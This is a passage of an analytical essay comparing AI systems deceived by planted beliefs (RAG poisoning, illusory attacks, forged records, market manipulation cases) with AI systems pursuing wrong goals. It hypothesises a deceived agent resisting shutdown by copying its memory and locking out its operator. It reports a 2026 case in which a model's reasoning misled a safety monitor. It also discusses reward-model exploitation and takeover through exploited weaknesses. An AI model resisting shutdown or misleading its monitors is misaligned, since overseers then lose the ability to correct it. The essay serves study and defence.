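Tests published by 2026 don't show whether newer defences are better than RobustRAG. Xu and colleagues point out that researchers test defences against different attackers and measure success differently, so the scores can't be ranked. They name RobustRAG as one of the few defences tested against attackers who know how it works. Many newer methods also rely on most sources being honest. One of them, ReliabilityRAG, looks for the largest group of passages that are consistent with one another.

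*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a detector that calculates which words in each retrieved document most influence the model's answer. If the same influential words keep appearing in several documents, and a second round of the calculation confirms the pattern, TRACE flags the documents as poisoned. This is nearly the opposite of RobustRAG's voting, which treats agreement between documents as a sign of truth rather than of an attack. Agreement alone can't distinguish the two, because accurate documents agree with each other just as planted documents supporting the same lie do.

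In its balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks across three models and wrongly flagged about 13% of honest document sets. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 7.7%. On 17 questions selected because at least three honest passages clearly supported the right answer, the balanced setting raised false alarms 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE can't determine by itself whether a consensus is honest.

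Even the ordinary false-alarm rate would be a problem if attacks were rare. If one question in 1,000 had poisoned documents, the balanced setting would raise about 130 false alarms for every real attack. A system that refused to answer after each alarm would lose about an eighth of its answers to questions without poisoned documents. TRACE would also probably miss attacks that plant only one or two documents, because in this setting a word has to appear in at least four documents. Chen and colleagues used PoisonedRAG as their main test, with five planted documents per question and five retrieved.

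An attacker may also want the system to refuse to answer. Xu and colleagues describe attacks such as MutedRAG, in which an attacker plants documents that make a system refuse legitimate questions. If a system refuses whenever its sources conflict, the attacker only needs to plant a contradiction. Few benchmarks focus mainly on such attacks.

### Checking where information came from

A system can also check *provenance*, the record of where information came from and who has handled it. Unlike a filter, a provenance check doesn't depend on false text looking strange. Some systems attach cryptographic signatures to documents and trace each answer back to signed evidence. Checking signatures would have exposed the forged message that authorised an assistant to send payroll files, unless the attacker had the owner's key.

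A signature proves who sent a claim but not whether it is true, so it would not expose the false refund offer. RAGRank, one of the defences that Tran and colleagues review, therefore also considers a source's authority. This could lower the ranking of an accurate but little-known website while leaving a maliciously edited Wikipedia page near the top. A system that accepts only approved sources will also have to refuse questions that only other sources can answer.

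Other tools trace a bad answer back to the documents that caused it. Tran and colleagues note that such tools mostly diagnose failures rather than prevent them. The tools could still help with the correction test by locating the planted entry, but some, including RAGForensics, are useful only once someone suspects the answer is wrong.

### Attacks designed to look normal

Some attackers can avoid producing any suspicious pattern. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, study an attacker who changes what an agent observes and tries to reduce its reward as much as possible without being noticed. They write ρ for the probability distribution of everything the agent sees and does when there is no attack, and ρ_ν for the same distribution under an attack ν. The attacker has to satisfy

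KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily a statistical test could tell the two distributions apart. If it is zero, no test can do better than guessing, and the attack is called a perfect illusory attack.

In one example, a task begins in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses one of two actions. With accurate observations, it earns 1 on average. An attacker who always shows it the wrong state reduces this to 0. But the agent sees state 1 two thirds of the time, twice as often as it should, and can eventually notice.

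A more careful attacker lies every time the true state is 1 and half the time when the true state is 2. The agent then sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is the normal rate. It receives a false observation in two out of three rounds and earns 1/6 on average, but nothing in its observations reveals the attack.

The agent in this example doesn't observe its rewards while it acts. If it did, low rewards would reveal the attack. Real systems often see the results of their actions, though sometimes too late. A hospital, for example, would eventually notice that overdoses were harming patients.

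Monitoring still has some value, because the attacker has to tell the truth a third of the time to avoid detection. The attacker also has to know what normal observations look like and be able to change them. But if the attacker controls everything a system observes, better reasoning can't expose a perfect deception. The system needs some information that the attacker doesn't control. In the example, an uncorrupted second look at the state would expose a lie in a given round with probability 2/3. Second looks in three rounds would expose at least one lie 96% of the time.

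Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences may not be enough. They call for better ways to detect anomalies and for protection in the hardware and the wider system. For a car, this could mean a sensor with its own protected connection to the brakes.

### When a check is worth its cost

A second look usually costs something. Suppose the dispensing machine from the dosing example receives a test result of "deficient", which is false with probability *d*. The hospital can check it accurately by sending a new blood sample to another laboratory, at a cost of 2. With the same payoffs as before, the machine's options have these expected values:

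double dose without checking: 10 − 110d

standard dose without checking: 4 + 6d

check, then give the right dose: 8

| Chance that the result is false | Double dose | Standard dose | Check first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 4.1 | 8 | Double dose |
| 5% | 4.5 | 4.3 | 8 | Check first |
| 30% | −23 | 5.8 | 8 | Check first |
| 80% | −78 | 8.8 | 8 | Standard dose |

Checking is best when *d* is between 2/110 (about 1.8%) and 4/6 (about 66.7%). Below that range, false results are too rare to justify a check. Above it, the patient is probably normal, so the machine can give the standard dose without checking. A check is most valuable when *d* is about 5.2%, where the two doses are equally good, and would then be worth a loss of up to 5.7.

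This calculation is simple if false results come from a faulty instrument with a known error rate, but attackers can change *d* in response to what the hospital does. Suppose the hospital finds that only 1% of past results were false and stops checking. Attackers can then forge more results and push *d* above 1.8%. If the hospital checks everything, forgery stops working and the attackers may give up, which makes the checks look like a waste of money.

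Past records can also mislead the hospital, which may never learn which records were forged if it doesn't check results. An average can hide a targeted attack, because someone who wants to harm one patient can make *d* close to 100% for that patient while hardly changing the hospital-wide average.

The hospital could check results at random, often enough that an attacker would expect to lose more than they gain by forging one. If an attacker gains *G* from a successful forgery and loses *L* if caught, the probability of a check must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *G*, checking slightly more than one result in ten is enough. But an anonymous attacker in another country may lose almost nothing if a forgery fails, and the hospital would then have to check nearly every result.

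It could also stop trying to estimate *d* and choose the option with the best worst case. Checking guarantees a value of 8 whatever *d* is, while the standard dose guarantees only 4 and the double dose could be worth −100. With this policy, the hospital would lose 2 on every honest result. The guarantee depends on the check being independent, because looking up the same result again in a compromised database would return the same forgery.

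### Limits that hold whatever the system believes

Some protections work even if the deception is perfect. If the dispensing machine has a valve that physically can't release more than the standard dose, no forged test result can make it give an overdose. The valve prevents a loss of 110 for each normal patient whom an attacker would have overdosed, but causes a loss of 6 for each patient who really is deficient. So it is worth having only if attackers would otherwise overdose more than one normal patient for every 18 or so deficient patients.

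Designers may want to reduce this drawback by allowing exceptions, but an exception can make the limit depend on a belief again. For example, if the valve opens in an emergency, an attacker can fake one. Anthropic's advice to phrase limits as instructions helps with part of this problem, but it relies on the model obeying them, while disconnecting the network does not.

Hard limits are less suitable when doing too little is also dangerous. A car that could never brake harder than 5 metres per second squared would stop less violently for phantom obstacles. But if it were travelling at 15 metres per second and a real pedestrian appeared 15 metres ahead, it would hit them at about 8.7 metres per second, or 19 miles per hour. With full braking, it could stop in time.

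Taking small, reversible steps can lose less value than running a check. The dispensing machine could give every patient the standard dose, observe the response and give more only if the patient needed it. Suppose the response reliably reveals a deficiency and the delay lowers the value for a deficient patient by 1. Treatment then has a value of 10 for normal patients and 9 for deficient patients, whatever the test result. This is better than running a check, which lowers the value by 2.

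A software agent can limit the harm from a false belief by moving files into quarantine instead of deleting them, or by holding a payment to a new account for a day. Someone has to use that time to look for mistakes, or the fraudster gets the money a day later. Delay can also do harm, because an agent that waits before shutting out a real intruder gives them more time to do damage.

Before taking an action that can't be undone, such as sending payroll files outside the company, a system should get confirmation from a source the attacker doesn't control. For example, if an email contains new bank details for a supplier, someone should call the supplier on a number the company already had, because any number in the email may belong to the attacker.

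If two independent sources each have a 5% chance of being false, both are false only 0.25% of the time. But if each is unavailable 3% of the time, a rule that requires both will block about 6% of legitimate actions. An attacker can block more by disabling either source. A human approver adds another weakness, because someone who gets hundreds of routine requests a day may stop reading them.

Designers should decide in advance which actions need confirmation from a second source, because a deceived system may also be wrong about which actions it can undo. An agent that falsely believes it has a backup will think it can safely delete the original.

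## How dangerous planted beliefs are compared with wrong goals

An agent that deletes the only copy of a file because it falsely believes there is a backup does the same damage as an agent that wanted the file gone. But the deceived agent would help recover the file if someone told it the truth, while the other might look for any remaining copies to delete.

*2-D Robustness* gives a similar reason for considering goal failures generally more dangerous than capability failures. A capable system with the wrong goal might hinder people who try to shut it down. The note matches capability failures to what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls benign failures, in which a system handles a situation badly, and goal failures to what he calls malign failures, in which it stays competent but works towards an unintended goal. Christiano counts behaviour that serves an outside attacker as benign,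 because such failures don't systematically work against human values. He still thinks they could be catastrophic when the stakes are high, as human incompetence could be.

The argument that planted beliefs are less dangerous than wrong goals has four premises, held by different people. First, security researchers who have tried attacks outside the laboratory stress that an attacker needs access to the system. Second, the attacker must keep the lie going, which follows from the work of Liu and of Franzmeyer, whose attackers have to keep false observations consistent. Third, Hume's account of desire suggests that a system with the right goal will accept correction, because it should stop wanting to do the harmful thing when it learns the truth. Fourth, such a system has no reason to protect its error, whereas a system with the wrong goal may protect that goal, as *2-D Robustness* warns.

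### How hard it is to reach a system

The most detailed support for the access premise comes from RAND, a US research organisation that advises the military. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined US forces using AI to search aerial photographs, radar images and intercepted communications for a valuable asset that an enemy wanted to hide. They assumed that the enemy couldn't alter data inside the US network, because anyone with that much access could do more destructive things than fool a detector.

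Researchers designed patches with full knowledge of the detectors, attached printed copies to a Jeep, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed versions worked only at low altitude, because above about 100 feet the camera couldn't resolve the pattern. At realistic surveillance distances, an effective patch might have to be the size of a football field, which is too big to use on a moving vehicle.

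Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a patch that worked 99% of the time would still let the system identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, presumably at 30 frames a second. The calculation assumes the patch's failures are spread evenly. In the tests on commercial cars, each attack worked either every time or never, so a real vehicle might stay hidden longer.

Simple methods often reduced accuracy more than sophisticated ones. Adding specially calculated noise to voice recordings reduced a speaker-identification system's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while ordinary static reduced it to 56% and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar detector's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored it to 56%.

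The RAND researchers conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. They expect combining several kinds of sensor to reduce the risk further, but they also describe an accident in which such a system failed without an attacker. In 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and LiDAR killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded her previous path each time.

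The study leaves decoys for future work, so it covers only half of the problem. A decoy plants a belief in something that isn't there, and the evidence from traffic signs suggests that this may be easier than hiding something real. In the RAND scenario, people check every detection, so an enemy could also use decoys to waste their time until they stopped trusting the system.

Other assessments mostly agree with RAND about access, though not all are independent of it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND study when it warns that attacks from academic research may fail in practice. It adds that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical if the attacker can get into the computers. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says published attacks tend to ignore redundant sensors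 and the difficulty of gaining access. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, says attacks on AI components could have serious consequences, but it calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against probably most of them.

This is good evidence that hiding a vehicle from a military drone is hard, but weaker evidence about planted beliefs in general. An attacker can also plant a belief with an ordinary cyberattack, by breaking into a database and changing a record. Many attackers don't need to break into anything, because an AI office assistant reads email from strangers and a chatbot that searches the web reads pages anyone can publish.

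### One source, many systems

An attacker with access to one source can also deceive many systems. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents, and an attacker has a 1% chance of deceiving each one. If the attacks are independent, the attacker will deceive 10 companies on average and will almost certainly not deceive all of them. If the agents all rely on one source that the attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting, the average is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 go wrong together. Banks or courts that could deal with 10 bad payments might not cope with 1,000 at once.

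A false claim in a shared source can be corrected in one place. Agents that look it up again will then get the truth, but agents that stored the claim in memory or learned it in training will not. Shared sources make planted beliefs more dangerous by spreading them to many agents, but wrong goals can be just as widespread, since thousands of copies of one model would share the same flaw.

### Two lies in automated markets

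In two real cases, automated systems in financial markets followed their rules on misleading information. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices began to fall almost immediately. The Dow Jones index dropped by about 1%, then recovered within minutes as AP and the White House denied the story. Reuters reported at the time that the fall briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of S&P 500 companies.

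Many observers blamed trading programs, some of which scan news and social media and trade on what they find. It is unclear how much of the selling came from these programs and how much from people. Other programs may have sold only because prices were falling, in which case the false tweet would have affected them even though they never processed it.

A program that sold because of the tweet would meet all four conditions for acting skilfully on a planted belief, since selling would have been sensible if the news were true. The episode also supports the view that planted beliefs are less dangerous than wrong goals, because the lie lasted only minutes and prices recovered once people denied it. Most of the $136.5 billion was a temporary fall in valuation, although anyone who sold near the bottom took a real loss.

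The second case ended less well. Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform that lent money against its customers' holdings. It ran on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg built a large position that would gain value if the price of Mango's token rose. He then bought enough of the token on several exchanges to push the price up sharply. Mango's software used prices from those exchanges, so it valued his position very highly and let him borrow against it.

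He took about $110 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). He later returned $67 million under a settlement with the organisation that governed the platform, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. That left about $43 million.

If the collateral had been worth what the software recorded, the loans would have been safe. The price feed was accurate in a narrow sense, because people had paid those prices, but the software falsely assumed that the collateral would cover the loans. Every piece of information could be true while the conclusion was wrong, as when an attacker misleads a system by leaving out inconvenient facts.

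The criminal case raised a similar issue. A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but on 23 May 2025 a federal judge vacated two of the convictions and acquitted him of the third charge, wire fraud. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the judge did so because prosecutors hadn't linked his trading closely enough to New York, where they brought the case, and hadn't proved that he made a false statement. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed the trading on other platforms by its effect on the wider market. The ruling therefore doesn't mean that a trader may do anything a platform's code allows. Prosecutors have appealed and argue that the judge ignored critical evidence, as DL News reported in *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango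 Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* (2026).

Eisenberg had to keep the price high only until he had withdrawn the money. The software didn't resist correction either. Once the token's price fell again, it would have refused the same loans, but this didn't help the depositors because he had already withdrawn the money. A short lie can do lasting damage if it leads to an action that can't be undone, so the need to maintain a lie protects people only while the harm is still reversible.

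### Corrections that a system has learned to distrust

An attacker can also prepare a system to reject the truth. Suppose a forged notice has made an agent 99% confident that a supplier has changed its bank account. An employee then tells the agent that the notice is fake. If the agent treats such a message as 50 times as likely when the notice is fake as when it is real, the odds that the notice is fake rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%. A second, independent message with the same weight would raise the probability to about 96%.

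But the forged notice might also have warned that criminals were about to send messages denying it. The agent would then expect denials whether the notice was genuine or fake, so even 100 of them would leave it as confident as before. If the agent thought denials were more likely when the notice was genuine, each one would strengthen the false belief.

A lie of this kind can even make a system protect its false belief. If the attacker convinces the agent that the person about to clear its memory is an intruder, the agent tries to serve its goal by copying the memory elsewhere or locking the person out. *2-D Robustness* gives resistance to shutdown as a reason to fear wrong goals, but a system with the right goal could behave in the same way. The dominance result doesn't rule this out, because resistance would be right if the person really were an intruder.

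Designers could give resistance to shutdown such a low value that no belief would justify resisting. Real intruders could then shut the system down more easily, but that may be acceptable if the alternative is a system that an attacker can turn against its operators.

There is still some reason to think that deceived systems accept correction. To prevent this, an attacker has to anticipate the correction and discredit it in advance, while a capable system with the wrong goal could have a reason to resist any correction. Operators can also fix a deceived system without persuading it, by deleting the false entry or restarting from an earlier copy, if they find the problem while they still control the system.

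### When the deceiver is another AI

Planted beliefs and wrong goals can also combine when an AI system with the wrong goal deceives one with the right goal. Gleave's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR AI, argues that this could undermine many plans for making advanced AI safe.

Most such plans use helper systems to train or check a main system. For example, developers may train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model mistakenly gives gibberish a high score, the main system can learn to write gibberish. The training then rewards the main system in part for making the helper believe that something bad is good.

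The main system doesn't need to intend any of this. Gleave notes that the "adversary" may be a fairly simple optimisation process that finds the helper's mistakes by trial and error. Calling the result a planted belief would be a stretch, because nothing is trying to deceive the helper. But if the main system understood that a helper was checking it and wanted to pass, the helper's mistake would fit the definition.

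Gleave rates the risk for several kinds of plan and describes the ratings as subjective. The risk is high if the main system trains on a helper's scores. It is low to medium if the main system only imitates human examples, since that gives it little incentive to fool anyone, or if developers use the helper only to inspect the main system. However, if a system fails an inspection, a company that has spent heavily on it will probably adjust it and try again, which gives the system another chance to get past the helper.

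Gleave uses the game of Go to show that great skill doesn't prevent such failures. He and his colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It still won 76% when KataGo examined 10 million possibilities before each move, although about 2,000 were enough to make KataGo strongly superhuman. The result is striking because designers build Go programs specifically to withstand an opponent.

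Gleave nevertheless agrees that a deceived system is by itself less dangerous than one with wrong goals. He doesn't expect AI systems to cause a catastrophe simply because someone exploits them. He mainly worries that deceived helper systems will fail to catch a misaligned main system. He worries less that a well-intentioned but gullible system may be unable to restrain hostile people or misaligned AI systems.

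Anthropic's investigation of the 2026 break-ins produced a small example of a deceived helper. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have detected the incidents. They would have caught all of them except the one in which Mythos 5 published malicious code. In that case, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

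Mythos 5 may not have been trying to fool anyone, since it was writing the reasoning for its own use. But the monitor apparently did its job sensibly based on a false account. Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and that the classifiers it uses with Claude Fable 5, another of its models, would have blocked all three main incidents. This supports Gleave's recommendation to use several independent helpers of different kinds, so that a story that convinces one may not convince the rest.

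### Objections to Gleave

One reader of Gleave's post argued that ordinary training with human feedback doesn't need a reward model that resists every trick. If the main system learns to exploit the reward model, people will see the strange answers and correct the reward model. Training would then need more feedback but wouldn't fail. The reader expected the amount of extra feedback to fall, because larger models seem to learn more from each piece.

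Gleave accepted part of the argument but thought the extra feedback might grow exponentially. He also worried that, before people notice a mistake, training might reward a part of the system that works against its developers. Further training might then remove that part or only make it better at hiding. As a precaution, he suggested returning the main system to an earlier version whenever people correct the reward model, so that it keeps nothing it learned from exploiting the mistake.

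They didn't settle how serious such a mistake would be. The critic expected a fooled reward model to produce a worse product, which the company would have strong commercial reasons to fix. That seems right for gibberish, which anyone can spot. It is less convincing for answers that fool people too, which both regarded as a separate and serious problem.

Another reply was that gullibility could be useful in a misaligned system, because testers might trick it into admitting that it had already broken into a server. Gleave agreed, but thought this might work only for a short time, because a capable enough system could repair its own weaknesses. But another commenter worried that if much of the economy ran on AI systems with unrepaired weaknesses, a misaligned AI otherwise too weak to take over might succeed by exploiting them.

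In a later interview, *Exploitable by Default* on The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave said it might just about be possible to make Go programs really hard to attack. This did not reassure him much about general-purpose systems, which people are giving access to more and more things.

### Whether more capable systems are safer

A more capable system may notice more lies, but it can also do more with the ones it believes. If attackers make *N* attempts, each succeeds with probability *p*, and each success causes damage *D*, the expected harm is

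H = N × p × D

Suppose a new model believes half as many lies as the old one, but its owners let it control three times as much money. If the number of attempts stays the same, the expected harm rises by half. Expected harm falls only if *p* shrinks by a larger factor than *N* × *D* grows.

Both *N* and *D* will probably grow. A system that controls more money is a more attractive target, and owners tend to give a system more authority after it has worked well for a while. For example, a company might let its agent make payments without approval after a year without mistakes. An attacker who waited until then could gain more from the same lie.

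The evidence about *p* is mixed. Experiments with planted documents found no consistent relationship between a model's capability and its gullibility. Work on image recognition suggests that resistance to attack can lag far behind ordinary skill. In 2023, Gleave reported that the best systems correctly classified 91.0% of ordinary images on ImageNet, a standard test. A leading defended system could guarantee correct answers on 77.8% if an attacker made extremely small changes to the pixels. With changes three times as large, still invisible to people, that figure fell to 54.6%, below the 62% that AlexNet, a system from 2012, had managed on unaltered images.

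Those are old figures for a narrow kind of attack, and a guarantee is a stricter standard than ordinary accuracy. Gleave also considers a more hopeful explanation, that present systems are easy to fool because they don't understand much, and that greater understanding will solve the problem. Training on more varied data does make image classifiers harder to fool. But human intelligence hasn't made people immune to manipulation. Some cult members have given up their possessions, and even their lives, because of what others led them to believe.

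The effect of capability is clearer for wrong goals than for planted beliefs. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* expected capability failures to disappear and goal failures to get worse as systems improved. Planted beliefs fit neither prediction well. Better systems will probably reject more of the crude lies, but they will still need a reliable way to check private facts, and they will have to use it.

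Organisations can therefore also reduce the harm without making models harder to fool. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that they can defend themselves through the design of the larger system and its procedures. For example, a limit on payments reduces *D* in the formula even if *p* stays the same.

### A perfect reasoner that suspects a simulation

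In theory, even a perfect reasoner with the right goal might act on a false belief. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes *anthropic capture*, in which an AI suspects it is in a computer simulation and changes its behaviour to suit whoever might be running it. If it thinks the simulators may reward cooperation, it may cooperate even if they don't exist. Bostrom discusses this partly as a way to restrain a dangerous AI, but the same suspicion could mislead an AI with a good goal.

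Christiano made a more technical version of the argument in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), and Mark Xu explained it at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The argument is about an ideal reasoner that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. The reasoner gives a program of length *L* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more.

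Some short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might realise that there are reasoners that give shorter programs more weight, and try to influence them. They would choose a reasoner facing an important decision, reproduce everything it had observed so far, and then add a false prediction that led it to do what they wanted. If the program describing these beings and their output were 10 bits shorter than the one describing the reasoner's real world and its place there, it would have 1,024 times the weight. The reasoner would trust the false prediction, even though its goal was right and its calculations were correct.

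One objection is that no computer can run this ideal method, and real AI systems learn in quite different ways. The program with the deceivers also might not be shorter, and beings in different universes might not agree on what to make the reasoner do. If they disagreed, their influence might largely cancel out. A false prediction would also count heavily against the program that made it once the reasoner saw what really happened. Supporters reply that the deceivers would save their lie for a decision that couldn't be reversed, which is the same advantage Eisenberg had.

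The argument depends on too many uncertain assumptions to show much about how likely planted beliefs are in practice. But it suggests that perfect reasoning and a good goal may not be enough if the reasoner starts with the wrong expectations. Anthropic's research model reached a similar false conclusion, that the real internet was a replica, without any influence from another universe.

### Planted beliefs and wrong goals side by side

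| | Planted belief | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Depends on attackers with access and a motive; easy where a system reads public text | Needs no attacker; can arise from ordinary training |
| Severity | Can match a wrong goal in a single act; greater if many systems share a source | Potentially greater overall, because the system can keep looking for ways to pursue the goal |
| Duration | Minutes for a false tweet, but indefinite for a falsehood learned in training | Lasts until someone changes the system, which may resist |
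| Detectability | Good if there is an independent source to check; poor if the attacker controls every source | Poor if the system behaves well until its situation changes |
| Ease of repair | Easy for a known false entry; hard for poisoned training or an irreversible act | Sometimes easy in simple systems; uncertain in capable ones that can hide the problem |

Planted beliefs look most dangerous at present because of how likely they are. Anyone can post a false document, and many systems will believe it, although there is little evidence so far of serious physical harm. A wrong goal can do damage without an attacker, but only if the goal is harmful and the system is capable enough to act on it. Limited capability will protect people less as systems gain skill and authority.

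Wrong goals are worse than planted false beliefs mainly because the harm can be more severe and last longer. A deceived system does what would make sense if the lie were true, and its attacker usually has to invent another lie to make it do something else. A capable system with a harmful goal can work out the next step itself, try a different plan if one fails, and treat the people correcting it as an obstacle.

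The comparison is closer for detection and repair. The CoinRun agents had the wrong goal, and changing 2% of their training levels largely fixed it. A medical model trained on false articles may have a good goal, but its false beliefs could be much harder to find and remove.
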